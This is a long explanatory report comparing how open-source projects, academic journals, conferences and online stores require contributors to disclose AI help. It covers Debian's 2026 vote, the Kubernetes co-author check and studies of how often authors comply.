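Gentoo, a version of Linux that users build from source code, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024. Its council was worried about copyright, quality and ethics, so a court ruling that settled the copyright question would remove only one of its reasons. NetBSD, another operating system, allows exceptions. Since May 2024 its developers have presumed AI-generated code to be "tainted", their term for code with doubtful licensing, and need written approval from the project's core group before adding it. The news site It's FOSS reported that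 both rules were still in force when Linux 7.0 came out.

Only about one in seven of the policies that Hora and colleagues classified in their survey forbade AI-written code, which suggests that outright bans are much rarer than Posch implied in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (October 2026). Posch wrote that most open-source projects had banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, partly over copyright and licensing, which makes the kernel sound like more of an exception than it is.

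### Two readings of the same certificate

The kernel's developers read the certificate as a way to make someone answerable. On this reading, Ines may use any tool, and by signing she accepts the consequences if it turns out she had no right to submit its output. According to their guidelines, the certificate has already covered many tool-generated contributions. Some came from Coccinelle, a program that uses a script to make the same change throughout a body of code.

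The comparison with older tools is weak on licensing. A developer who runs Coccinelle can see both the script and the code it changes, so they know where the result came from. Torvalds's comparison with compilers is weak for a similar reason. Some compilers insert their own code into the finished program, but the makers of GCC, the compiler most often used for Linux, wrote an explicit exception into its licence to allow this. An AI vendor can give up its own claim to a model's output, but it can't grant permission for someone else whose code the model has reproduced.

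QEMU's developers treat the certificate as a statement of fact that needs some basis. They think Ines should not say she has the right to submit the code without a good reason to believe it, and they don't accept the agent's output as one. This reading is closer to the wording of clause (b), which depends on what the contributor knows about an earlier work. But it assumes that a model's output derives enough from its training data for the licences on that data to matter, even when the output contains no recognisable passage from it. If most output copies nobody's protected code, QEMU is rejecting many patches that contributors had the right to submit.

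The strict reading also sets a higher standard for AI than for people. Programmers learn from code under all kinds of licences, including code that belongs to former employers, and sometimes repeat it without noticing. QEMU accepts their sign-offs anyway. A person who copies a long passage does usually know it and can say where it came from, whereas Ines can't reliably find this out from her agent. But this difference is much smaller for a short fix to QEMU's own code, because there may be only one sensible way to write it.

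Neither policy takes much account of how the risk varies with the kind of code. Ines has better grounds for signing a 10-line correction that only makes sense inside one program than a 500-line encryption library that an agent produced from a single prompt. NetBSD could allow for this difference when it approves code, and QEMU could do so when it considers exceptions. The kernel project leaves the decision to individual maintainers, who can ask for more information about a patch like the encryption library. Now that the tag is gone, they will have to rely on the cover letter or their own suspicion to know when to ask.

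## What do open-source projects require contributors to disclose?

Among popular open-source projects with a written AI policy, about half require contributors to disclose AI use. The disclosure usually goes in the pull request description, but these projects differ on how much AI help must be disclosed and what the contributor should say about it. Some projects also forbid certain marks of AI use that others require.

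### A survey of 281 policies

Hora and colleagues started with the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories with at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. They searched each one for AI rules in dedicated policy files, general contributor guides and instruction files for coding agents, and found a policy in 245. They then added 36 well-known projects and organizations, such as the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281. The three researchers divided the policies among themselves and classified them by hand. As a check, two of them separately classified the same 30 policies on six points each, and they agreed on 162 of the 180 answers.

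This search found a policy in only about one in eight of the 2,000 repositories. The true share may be higher, because some projects keep their rules on a separate website. Even so, the survey's percentages apply to projects with written rules, and a developer like Ines will often come across a project that has none.

Of the 281 policies, 137 (48.8%) require disclosure, 131 (46.6%) don't mention it and 13 (4.6%) expressly make it optional. Most of the 281 (83.3%) permit or encourage AI-written code, and 42 (14.9%) forbid it. A project that bans AI code has less reason to ask who used it. If none of the 42 bans also requires disclosure, 57% of the remaining policies require it.

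An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), covered 118 policies from the top 1,000 repositories. It found that 51% required disclosure, close to the later figure, and that 78% allowed AI contributions. Hora and colleagues take the rise to 83.3% in the later study as a sign that projects are not becoming stricter. This is weak evidence because the later sample reached further down the popularity ranking and included the 36 hand-picked projects, and the earlier study grouped policies that discouraged AI with those that banned it.

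The policies specify a place for disclosure in 105 cases. The place is the pull request description in 68 of these and the commit message in 28, and the rest are issue descriptions (the text of bug reports and requests), comments and the code itself. Most disclosure therefore stays out of the project's permanent history. At least 32 of the 137 policies that require disclosure don't name a place. For instance, the policy of the search engine Meilisearch requires contributors to "transparently disclose" any use of generative AI but doesn't explain how.

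Projects vary more in what they want to know. Hora and colleagues counted 122 requests for particular information:

| What the contributor should state | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How they used AI | 56 | 46.0% |
| The name of the tool | 40 | 32.8% |
| How much of the work involved AI | 16 | 13.0% |
| The model's version | 9 | 7.4% |
| Which code the AI generated | 1 | 0.8% |

These rules also change quickly. The researchers tracked 92 dedicated policy files from the top 10,000 repositories and found that maintainers had revised 51% of them at least once, although nearly all the files were less than a year old. Only 31 of the 196 commits to these files clearly explained the change, and seven of those 31 concerned disclosure, including one that began requiring contributors to name their AI tools in issues.

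### How much help counts

RustPython requires contributors to disclose "all AI usage in any form". The *AI Contribution Guidelines* for Coder, a platform for remote programming, apply only when AI generated most of the pull request. Many projects fall between the two, asking for disclosure when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part and leaving contributors to decide what that means.

The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, sets more precise limits. Contributors may accept single-line AI completions without disclosing them. They may copy snippets of under 40 lines from a chatbot if they review every line and disclose the copying. They may not submit anything an agent wrote. Coder would require Ines to disclose the agent's part in her 200-line patch, but Graphite would refuse the patch even if she did.

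Other projects ask for a level of AI involvement. PicoClaw, an AI assistant whose developers built it largely with AI, has a form in every pull request with three choices:

- **Fully AI-generated:** AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- **Mostly AI-generated:** AI produced the draft, and the contributor made significant modifications.
- **Mostly human-written:** the contributor led, and AI provided suggestions or nothing at all.

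Where nearly everyone uses AI, disclosing the level of use gives a reviewer more information than a plain yes. But PicoClaw's third level covers both patches written without AI and patches that AI helped with, so reviewers can't use it to identify entirely human work. Kornia's levels separate the two, and its maintainers promise not to penalise anyone for choosing wrongly between "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated".

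Disclosure levels such as "fully AI-generated" and "mostly human-written" describe who produced the text, which is only a rough guide to how much care a patch needs. A fully AI-generated patch may be safer if Ines tests every line than a mostly human-written one that she barely checked. A short description of what the agent did and how she tested the result would help a reviewer more, but it takes longer to write and is hard to count with software.

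### When disclosure helps or hurts the contributor

The Deno project, which develops a program for running JavaScript, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request description and promises not to penalize them for it. But its maintainers reject pull requests "if there is suspicion of undisclosed AI usage", so disclosure is the safer choice for anyone who used AI. Contributors who didn't use it also risk rejection, because maintainers can act on suspicion without proof.

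A few projects see no reason to ask contributors whether they used AI. The developers of ClickHouse, a database, compare AI to a keyboard or an operating system, which nobody discloses either. The developers of goose, an AI agent, think it would be odd to contribute to an agent without having used one.

Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* lie between these positions. Disclosure is welcome but optional, and contributors should be ready to explain how they used the tool and what it changed. The aim, according to *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython* (2026), which announced the current wording, is to protect maintainers from large amounts of unreviewed AI output. In the discussion *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a member of Python's core team warned, much as Torvalds had, that authors can't be relied on to disclose AI use. The developer argued that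 reviewers should assume every pull request involved AI and treat any disclosure as a courtesy.

Python also lets contributors decide whether to keep the co-author trailers that agents add. In *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?* (2026), someone who had noticed many commits co-authored by Claude asked whether it had found the bugs, written the fixes or both. The developer behind most of these commits replied that the AI had prepared some pull requests almost entirely, while others had taken hours or days of joint work. The trailer was the same in both cases. Another Python developer estimated that more than 90% of their contributions in the past year had gone through Claude Code. Some of that developer's commits carry the trailer and others don't, partly because their computers are set up differently.

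Several projects that accept AI help forbid commit trailers that credit the AI. The maintainers of ZeroClaw, an AI agent, welcome AI-assisted work but don't want AI attribution in commit trailers or tool-generated footers in pull requests. The Requests project has a similar rule against co-author tags. Byrne (2026) added an automatic check to ComfyUI, an image-generation program. The check fails if a pull request has a co-author trailer for an agent on a list of known agents, and it gives the contributor instructions for removing the trailer. Under these rules, Ines can still tell reviewers about the agent in her own words.

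AI Contribution Policies, a website with policy texts that projects can copy, offers four templates. None lists disclosure as a requirement, and one, *Human Responsible* (2026), forbids it. That template does not regulate what contributors do on their own computers, but they must affirm that they wrote everything they submit. They may not add notes about AI tools, and maintainers may automatically close a submission that contains one. The template's reasoning is that "disclosure does not make an unacceptable contribution acceptable".

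That is true, but the rule also gives contributors a reason to hide AI use. Ines couldn't honestly submit her patch under this template, because the agent wrote most of it. If she submitted it anyway, it would have a better chance of being accepted if she didn't mention the agent. The rule could also hurt contributors who follow the policy. Someone who asked a chatbot to explain the existing code and then wrote a fix alone could have that fix closed for mentioning the chatbot.

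### Debian's vote

Volunteers develop Debian, a version of Linux on which many others are based. In February 2026, Lucas Nussbaum drafted a policy in *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), drawing on the policies of the Linux Foundation, Fedora and Matplotlib. He disclosed at the top that he had used AI tools to improve the draft and that an AI tool had suggested one of its clauses. After months of argument, Debian's developers voted between August 15 and 28 on eight competing proposals, including a later one from Nussbaum.

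Each voter ranked the options, including "None of the above", and Debian compared every pair of options to see which more voters preferred. The texts and tallies are in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the number of votes for the option in that row.

| Option | Position on AI-assisted work | Disclosure | Against "None of the above" | Against option 5 |
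|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban it through the Social Contract | No rule | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| 2 | Allow it with conditions | Contributors should disclose significant use | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| 3 | Reject it as far as practical | Contributors must disclose any use | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| 4 | Allow it for Debian's own work | Contributors should mark it | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| 5 | Neither endorse nor prohibit it | Encouraged but voluntary | 281–126 | – |
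| 6 | Encourage contributors to avoid it | Encouraged but voluntary | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| 7 | Ban AI output but allow AI for research and analysis | No rule | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| 8 | Encourage contributors to avoid it because of the climate | Appreciated | 225–176 | 154–244 |

Option 5 beat every other option and won. Of Debian's 1,045 developers, 425 voted, according to Debian's official count (2026).

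Matthias Geiger, who proposed the full ban, argued that the copyright status of AI output is too unclear for Debian's licensing rules. He also thought models make too many mistakes in Debian's unusual packaging work, and that newcomers who depend on them never learn enough to replace experienced maintainers. He criticised AI companies for collecting training data so aggressively that parts of Debian's websites had become unreachable. He accepted that a ban could be hard to enforce, but trusted developers to follow it in good faith. The ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed the Social Contract, Debian's founding statement of its commitments. It fell far short, because more voters ranked it below "None of the above" than above it.

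Gard Spreemann's option 7 focused on who does the work. A person can generate a patch in minutes and leave others to check its quality and licence, and he feared that this would erode trust among developers. His narrower ban, like QEMU's, covered only the AI output itself. Voters preferred this ban to "None of the above" by 213 votes to 192, so more of them found it acceptable than unacceptable, even though option 5 won.

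Pierre-Elliott Bécue, who proposed option 4, argued that AI use was already widespread and that banning it would be counter-productive and unenforceable. Marc Haber's winning text stresses that AI tools can save volunteers time, and holds AI-assisted work to the same standards as any other. Contributors must understand, review and test it, and answer for its quality and licence. The text also tells them to keep confidential material, such as unpublished details of security bugs, out of external AI services unless they have permission. It takes no position on who owns AI output.

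The proposals also differed on what disclosure is for. Ian Jackson's option 3 treated it as a duty, with disciplinary action for anyone who broke the rule. Bécue wanted marking to be normal practice, but noted that people may use AI completion without realising it, so he trusted them to judge when the rule applied. In option 6, Tobias Frost called disclosure a courtesy to colleagues who prefer to avoid AI-assisted work, and added that it shouldn't lead to different technical standards.

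The vote is only indirect evidence of what Debian's developers think about compulsory disclosure. In the closest test, the voluntary approach in option 5 beat option 2 by 203 to 148. But option 2 used "should" where option 3 used "must", and it also contained detailed conditions on licences and on the terms of AI tools. Some voters may have objected to those conditions but not to the disclosure rule.

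Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, points out that reviewers have no more information than a year earlier, because nobody has to tell them whether a model wrote a patch. She cites research by OX Security, which found that AI code was no worse than human code line for line but that its volume left less time for review. This is a fair objection to relying on review alone. Compulsory disclosure would help reviewers decide where to spend their time, but only if contributors complied, and it wouldn't reduce the number of patches.

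### The call to keep prompts with the code

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, made much stronger demands for disclosure. On June 18, 2026, it published advice that its staff and a group of volunteers had written for people who use AI in open-source work (*LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations*, 2026).

Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* calls full disclosure "a moral imperative". Under the recommendations, contributors should name the AI system and its version and briefly describe how it helped, in a machine-readable format in the commit log. The Conservancy argues that project leaders can't make good decisions about AI unless they can find out which contributions it assisted and by how much.

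The Conservancy also wants contributors to save their prompts, notes and other session records and archive them as if they were part of the "Corresponding Source", the GPL's term for the material needed to build, run and modify a program. Anyone who distributes a program under the GPL must make this material available. The recommendation doesn't directly tell contributors to publish their prompts, but treating them as source code would mean sharing them with everyone who receives the program.

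The Conservancy gives only "posterity" as a reason for saving these records, but the comparison with source code suggests another. If Ines wrote most of her patch by instructing an agent, her instructions may be the best guide to what she wanted the code to do, and a later developer may find them easier to revise than the code.

Unlike source code, though, prompts may not let a developer build the same program again, because they may produce different code each time and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. The records could also be long and full of failed attempts, and they carry the same privacy risk as the prompts that the Linux kernel's guidelines ask for. The Conservancy promised tutorials and templates to help automate the archiving, but someone would still have to check what the records reveal.

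Few other projects ask for anything like this. The survey's table of required information has no entry for prompts, although the maintainers of Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, ask for prompts or session logs "if possible". The Conservancy presents its advice as best practice, not as demands, and also supports projects that refuse AI contributions altogether.

Stefano Zacchiroli, one of the survey's three researchers, helped write these recommendations and seconded Nussbaum's proposal in the Debian vote, so he has a position in the debate he is measuring. This is a minor concern for the survey's counts, because the researchers published their data and anyone can check how they classified each policy.

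### Does Kubernetes block commits that name an AI co-author?

In the Python discussion about Claude's trailers, one participant understood that Kubernetes would now check whether co-authors had signed its contributor agreement, which would block commits that name an AI. This is broadly correct, but the check is not designed to find AI, and a contributor can pass it by editing the commit message.

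A program called EasyCLA checks each Kubernetes pull request for signed contributor licence agreements, which set the terms on which people contribute their work. Until April 2026, it checked each commit's author but not any co-authors. Cosgrove announced that Kubernetes had turned on the co-author check as part of its new AI policy. When asked, her colleague Benjamin Elder explained that the check applies to human co-authors too, and that leaving them out had been a configuration mistake.

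EasyCLA tries to match each Co-authored-by line to a GitHub account. If it can't find one, it posts instructions on the pull request. One solution, according to the Linux Foundation's guide, is to delete the line and run the check again. An AI tool can't sign the contributor license agreement even if it has an account. Kubernetes requires a signed agreement before merging, so a commit that lists Claude as co-author can't be merged until someone removes that line.

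If Ines deleted her agent's default trailer and disclosed nothing in the description, the check would still pass. It would also pass with a forbidden Assisted-by trailer, because EasyCLA checks only authors and co-authors. The check prevents one form of disclosure, and reviewers have to enforce the rest of the policy.

The check can also fail for contributors who never meant to name an AI. The maintainers of Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes subproject, use an AI reviewer called CodeRabbit. They warn contributors not to accept its suggestions with GitHub's "Commit suggestion" button, because that adds CodeRabbit as a co-author and makes the check fail.

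Brendan Burns objected that Kubernetes already accepts pull requests from Dependabot, a tool that automatically updates the software a project relies on. He asked why Copilot was different, and called it "busy work" to recreate Copilot's pull requests under his own name. Elder presumed that Dependabot's updates were acceptable because they are mechanical and involve no creative choices. The foundation that hosts Kubernetes had told the project that it needs to be able to trace each agreement to a human for legal purposes. If that is the purpose, Burns's extra work is useful because it identifies a person who has agreed to the project's terms.

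### Why no single default fits

Suppose Ines uses the same agent to fix a bug in each of four open-source programs that her employer uses. She could disclose the agent's help with a co-author trailer, an Assisted-by trailer or a sentence in the pull request description. The table shows whether each method would be enough on its own under Kubernetes's published rules and the rules Hora and colleagues quote for the other three projects.

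| Project | Co-authored-by trailer | Assisted-by trailer | Sentence in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Kafka | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deno | No | No | Yes |
| Nextcloud (file sharing) | No | No, needs the sentence too | No, needs Assisted-by too |
| Kubernetes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Yes |

Using both an Assisted-by trailer and a sentence would satisfy the first three projects' rules but break Kubernetes' rule. The rules differ because Nextcloud's maintainers want to trace AI use commit by commit, which requires a mark in the project's commit history, while Kubernetes' leaders want to keep vendors' names out of theirs. A contributor can learn each project's rule, but an agent that always discloses AI use the same way will sometimes break one.

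The best-known agents put their default mark in the commit, but projects ask for disclosure in the pull request description more than twice as often. Vendors could satisfy more projects by moving the mark to the description, but this wouldn't work everywhere. An agent can write the description only if the user lets it open the pull request, and LLVM, a project that makes compiler tools, strongly recommends that people write their own. LLVM also suggests an Assisted-by trailer in the commit message, so if a vendor dropped trailers, LLVM contributors using its agent would have to add one by hand.

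Turning attribution off by default would avoid forbidden trailers, but users would have to remember to disclose AI use wherever a project requires it. Leaving a co-author trailer on makes disclosure automatic but causes checks to fail in Kubernetes and ComfyUI, where the contributor at least finds out before the merge. In a project that bans the trailer but has no automatic check, the trailer could enter the permanent history if neither Ines nor the maintainers notice it.

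A vendor could instead have its agent look for the project's policy before making a commit and follow it. Many projects already keep their rules in files that agents can read. The agent could handle the format, such as choosing between an Assisted-by trailer and a sentence, but it would need Ines's help with the content, because it can't determine how much of the patch she will rewrite later or whether she thinks its part was "significant". It could draft a disclosure for her to correct before she submits the work. The vendor would still have to choose a default for the many projects that have no policy.

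## What do journals, conferences and online stores require authors to disclose?

Most leading academic journals let authors use AI to prepare a paper but require them to disclose it. Journals disagree about whether this includes copy-editing, much as software projects disagree about small amounts of help with code. Most authors who use AI seem not to disclose it, although estimates of how many do depend heavily on where researchers look for the statements. Among online stores, Amazon has asked authors to report AI-generated text privately, while Steam publishes game developers' answers about their use of AI.

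### Why an AI tool can't be an author

Medical journals treat authorship as responsibility as well as credit. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires every author to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted it or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for its accuracy and integrity. An AI tool might do much of the drafting, but it can't answer for the work, so ICMJE tells authors not to list one as an author or cite one as a source.

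The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, also gives legal reasons for not listing AI tools as authors. An AI tool has no legal standing, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright or licence agreement. Kubernetes' leaders used almost the same argument when they barred AI co-authors from commits.

ICMJE and COPE both want a separate statement about AI use, since the list of authors can't show it. ICMJE says journals should ask about AI use at submission, and authors should describe it in both the cover letter and the paper. Authors should disclose writing help in the acknowledgments, and the use of AI to collect data, analyse it or make figures in the methods section. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that the statement should name the tool and its purpose. COPE asks for the same information, but wants it in the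 methods section "or similar", even when the AI only helped with writing.

Suppose Ines expands her crash report into a paper for a medical computing journal, and the agent drafts most of the text and analyses the crash logs. Under ICMJE's rules, she would mention the drafting in the acknowledgments, the analysis in the methods section and both in her cover letter. She would be the only author and would be responsible for any errors the agent made.

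Journals apply these norms differently. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* covered 32 journals that orthopaedic researchers might publish in. Of these, 29 had an AI policy, and 28 of those required disclosure. Eleven asked for the statement in the methods section and four asked for it in a separate section. The rest specified the cover letter, several places or no particular place.

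Computer science conferences have been slower to adopt rules. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 conferences, and 29 of those conferences had borrowed closely from the policy of one of the field's large professional societies. None of the societies' policies specified what details a disclosure should contain, so an author could comply with a sentence as vague as "we used AI tools".

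### Where copy-editing ends

Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026. The policies exempt basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but authors must disclose using AI to translate text or to make substantive changes to sentence structure or the organisation of a passage. They needn't disclose AI features in specialist assistive technology that they use solely because of a disability.

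It isn't always easy to tell whether Elsevier requires an edit to be declared. If Ines asks a chatbot to "fix the English" in a paragraph she wrote herself, it may correct two commas or recast every sentence. Only the second needs a declaration, and she has to compare the result with her original to find out which she got. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, describes the same difficulty with the many journals that exempt grammar checks but not revising or editing.

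Springer Nature, another large publisher, removed its exemption for AI-assisted copy-editing altogether in 2026. In March, its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* did not require authors to declare such editing, which it defined to include changes to wording, style and tone. By November, the replacement, *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, asked them to declare it. Authors now put an "AI Use Declaration" at the end of the paper. If they used AI in the research itself, the declaration directs readers to the methods section for details.

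The new rule spares Ines from judging how much the chatbot changed, but the guidance isn't entirely consistent. It includes a table that sorts AI uses into green (permitted), amber (permitted with caution) and red (forbidden). The same table appears in *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026), a copy that one journal posted in August. Polishing the language is green, with only a note that disclosing it "enhances trust and transparency", which sounds optional. "Extensive copy editing" is amber and requires disclosure. The table therefore restores a distinction between light and heavy editing that the rest of the guidance has removed. Authors are also asked to declare the tool's version, the dates of use and their prompts, which is a lot to record for minor corrections.

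The machine-learning conference ICLR focuses mainly on AI's part in the reasoning behind a paper, whereas Elsevier's declaration mainly covers AI's part in the writing. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which applies to the 2027 conference, requires authors to disclose whether AI helped to propose hypotheses, prove claims, design experiments or interpret results. It only recommends disclosure if AI drafted parts of the paper, edited it or wrote code.

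Oddly, Ines must disclose AI help if she writes a paper in French and has a chatbot translate it, but not if she has the chatbot draft several sections in English from her notes. The compulsory and recommended lists also overlap. "Implement methods" is on the first and "create or edit software code" is on the second, although implementing a method in machine learning usually means writing code. An author unsure which applies would do better to disclose, and ICLR doesn't count the disclosure section towards the page limit.

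NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, required much less disclosure from main-track papers in 2026. Authors had to describe AI only if it was an important, original or non-standard part of how they implemented their method. The conference treated AI much like any other research equipment, which readers need to know about to repeat the experiment. The table compares what the four rules require authors to disclose.

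| Rule | Correcting grammar | Rewriting sentences | Drafting text | Writing code for the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the methods section |
| Springer Nature, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the methods section |
| ICLR 2027 | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, but required for implementing methods |
| NeurIPS main track, 2026 | No | No | Not mentioned | Only if important, original or non-standard |

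A list of tasks, like ICLR's, is easier for authors to apply than a word such as "substantive". The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, took this approach in August 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the policy includes a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses and explains why some are prohibited. But a list can't make every case clear, as ICLR's overlapping entries for code show.

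### Who reads the statement

A disclosure in a cover letter or submission form informs the editor, and one in the paper also informs readers. Elsevier prints the declaration in the published article, just before the references. In its suggested wording, authors name the tool and their reason for using it, and confirm that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility. In *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, an Elsevier article explaining the rules, Zhang (2026) says readers, reviewers and editors should all be able to see where AI played a meaningful part.

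Elsevier also advises authors to keep a fuller record for themselves, such as prompts, logs and tracked changes, and to be able to produce documentation if an editor asks. The Software Freedom Conservancy wants programmers to save similar material and share it with their code. Elsevier's approach protects authors' privacy better, since only an editor with a reason to ask would see the prompts, but it gives readers less information about exactly what the AI did.

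Some journals combine disclosure to the journal with disclosure to readers. JMIR (2023), a publisher of health research journals, updated its policy in October 2026 so that authors answer a dedicated question about generative AI when they submit, and the journal publishes the answer. Authors don't have to remember to write a statement, and the published answer can't differ from the one in the journal's files.

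Reviewers are a third audience, and they may not see the acknowledgments. NeurIPS hides authors' identities during review and tells authors to leave acknowledgments out of the version they submit. If Ines put her AI disclosure in the acknowledgments, as ICMJE recommends for writing help, the reviewers wouldn't see it before judging the paper. A disclosure section like the one ICLR requires avoids this problem.

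Several research organisations are trying to agree on one format for disclosing AI use. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) invites researchers to help draft a "Vancouver Standard", with support from COPE and a publishers' association. The first of three consultation rounds ended in February 2026, and the organisers expect to refine a draft between late 2026 and early 2027.

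### What happens on a breach

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose AI use may require corrective action and may count as misconduct in some circumstances. According to Library Learning Space (2025), COPE's 2025 guidelines list undisclosed AI use alongside fraud as a form of misrepresentation, and say journals should retract work in which they identify misrepresentation. A journal that followed this literally could retract a sound paper by Ines because she forgot to mention that a chatbot had rewritten her introduction.

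Conferences can reject papers over AI use before reviewing them. ICLR (2025) announced that it would reject papers without review if their authors had used language models extensively and not disclosed it. In 2026 NeurIPS used a model that detects AI-written text to screen submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It decided to reject 178 of them (18.4%) without review under the track's separate AI policy, and requested evidence of "substantial human engagement" for another 123.

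Asking for evidence is sensible because a detector can't tell whether an author broke a disclosure rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) that detectors estimate whether AI wrote the text, while the rules allow some uses, forbid others and often depend on what the author declared. They calculate that, at plausible rates of rule-breaking in peer review, even a good detector would flag more people who complied than people who broke the rules.

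Better detection wouldn't fix this. Suppose 300 papers contain AI-written text, and 250 of their authors either declared it or used AI only in ways the journal exempts. A perfect detector would flag all 300, but five in six flagged authors would have done nothing wrong. The editor would still have to compare each result with the author's declaration and the journal's rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want venues to collect structured disclosures for this purpose and give authors a way to contest a finding.

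### How many authors comply

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has some of the best evidence on compliance, because it can compare manuscripts with their authors' disclosures. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to 10 AACR journals between 2021 and 2024. The detector flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024 but only 10% of that year's methods sections, so authors may rely on AI more for summarising their work than for describing procedures.

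As a check, Evanko and Di Natale ran the detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when hardly any could have contained AI text. It flagged 40 of them, or 0.22%. False alarms at that rate would explain very little of the 23%.

AACR required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% did, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. That figure is probably a share of suspected AI users, not of all authors. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged abstracts in 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions, or one disclosure for every four flagged abstracts.

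The comparison is rough. Some authors who disclosed AI use may have used it outside the abstract, so fewer than one in four of the flagged papers may have come with a disclosure. The detector also couldn't distinguish AI-generated text from text that AI had translated or edited. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have their text flagged, which suggests that much of the use was for help with English. Some authors may not have thought they needed to disclose this.

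Two research letters found that authors disclosed AI use to medical journals at similarly low rates, according to the summary *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). The rate was 3.3% at 13 JAMA Network journals, which began asking authors about AI in 2023 (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*). It was 5.7% at 49 BMJ Group journals, which made disclosure compulsory in April 2024 (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*). Of the authors who disclosed AI use to the JAMA journals, 68% had used it to correct or refine their language.

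AlFayyad and colleagues compare the BMJ figure with surveys in which 50–76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because someone can use AI to search the literature or learn a statistical method without using it on a particular manuscript. A 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, cited in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, addressed disclosure more directly. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% hadn't, but said they would be willing to.

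The largest study, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), found a much wider gap. It examined 5,114 leading journals and the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. A language model classified each journal's policy, a second model checked the results, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. In January 2025, 3,556 journals required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure.

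He and Bu then estimated statistically how much of the text in large groups of papers came from AI. The estimate rose at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy. They concluded that the policies had not slowed AI adoption. But nearly all of the policies permitted AI and asked only for disclosure, so a journal whose authors all used AI and disclosed it would count as a failure by this measure.

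He and Bu's search for disclosures is more direct evidence of compliance. They could search the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI writing help. The rate reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated proportion of AI content was about 40 times higher. They describe this as one disclosure for every 40 papers that show signs of AI use.

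That ratio is 10 times AACR's, and much of the difference may come from where He and Bu looked. They counted statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections of published papers. That count would miss statements in a separate section before the references, which was the second most common place that journals prescribed and is where Elsevier's declarations appear. It would also miss anything that authors told the editor in a cover letter or a form, whereas AACR counted what authors told the publisher.

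Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Many 2023 papers went through review before their journal had a policy, and He and Bu didn't know when each policy began. Their method can't distinguish AI-generated text from polishing that is exempt from disclosure, so some of the missing disclosures weren't required. The searchable papers came disproportionately from open-access publishers, whose papers showed more signs of AI. If many papers each contained a little AI text, the number of authors who should have disclosed it could be larger than the ratio implies.

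Two-thirds of the papers with disclosures were in journals that had a policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. Unless the journals without policies published far more of the papers, authors whose journals required disclosure were hardly more likely to disclose than authors whose journals had no policy. With only 76 disclosures, though, even a substantial effect would be hard to detect.

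Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, covers the 2026 *PNAS* version of He and Bu's study, which analysed over a million full texts for signs of AI. Alex Glynn, a research literacy specialist Bradford interviewed, thought the true level of undisclosed use was probably higher still. When told that He and Bu had described authors as taking a "cautious approach" to disclosure because they feared for their reputations, Glynn said, "I would describe it as a lie." He wanted publishers to stop exempting "light editing", since nobody can say where it ends. Springer Nature has since asked authors to declare copy-editing, but none of these studies is recent enough to show whether they do.

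### Amazon and Steam

In September 2023, Amazon introduced a disclosure rule for Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service. Authors must tell Amazon about text, images or translations that an AI tool created, even if they edited them heavily. They don't have to disclose "AI-assisted" work, which they created themselves and then used AI to edit, refine or check. Using AI to brainstorm also counts as assistance if the author then writes the text.

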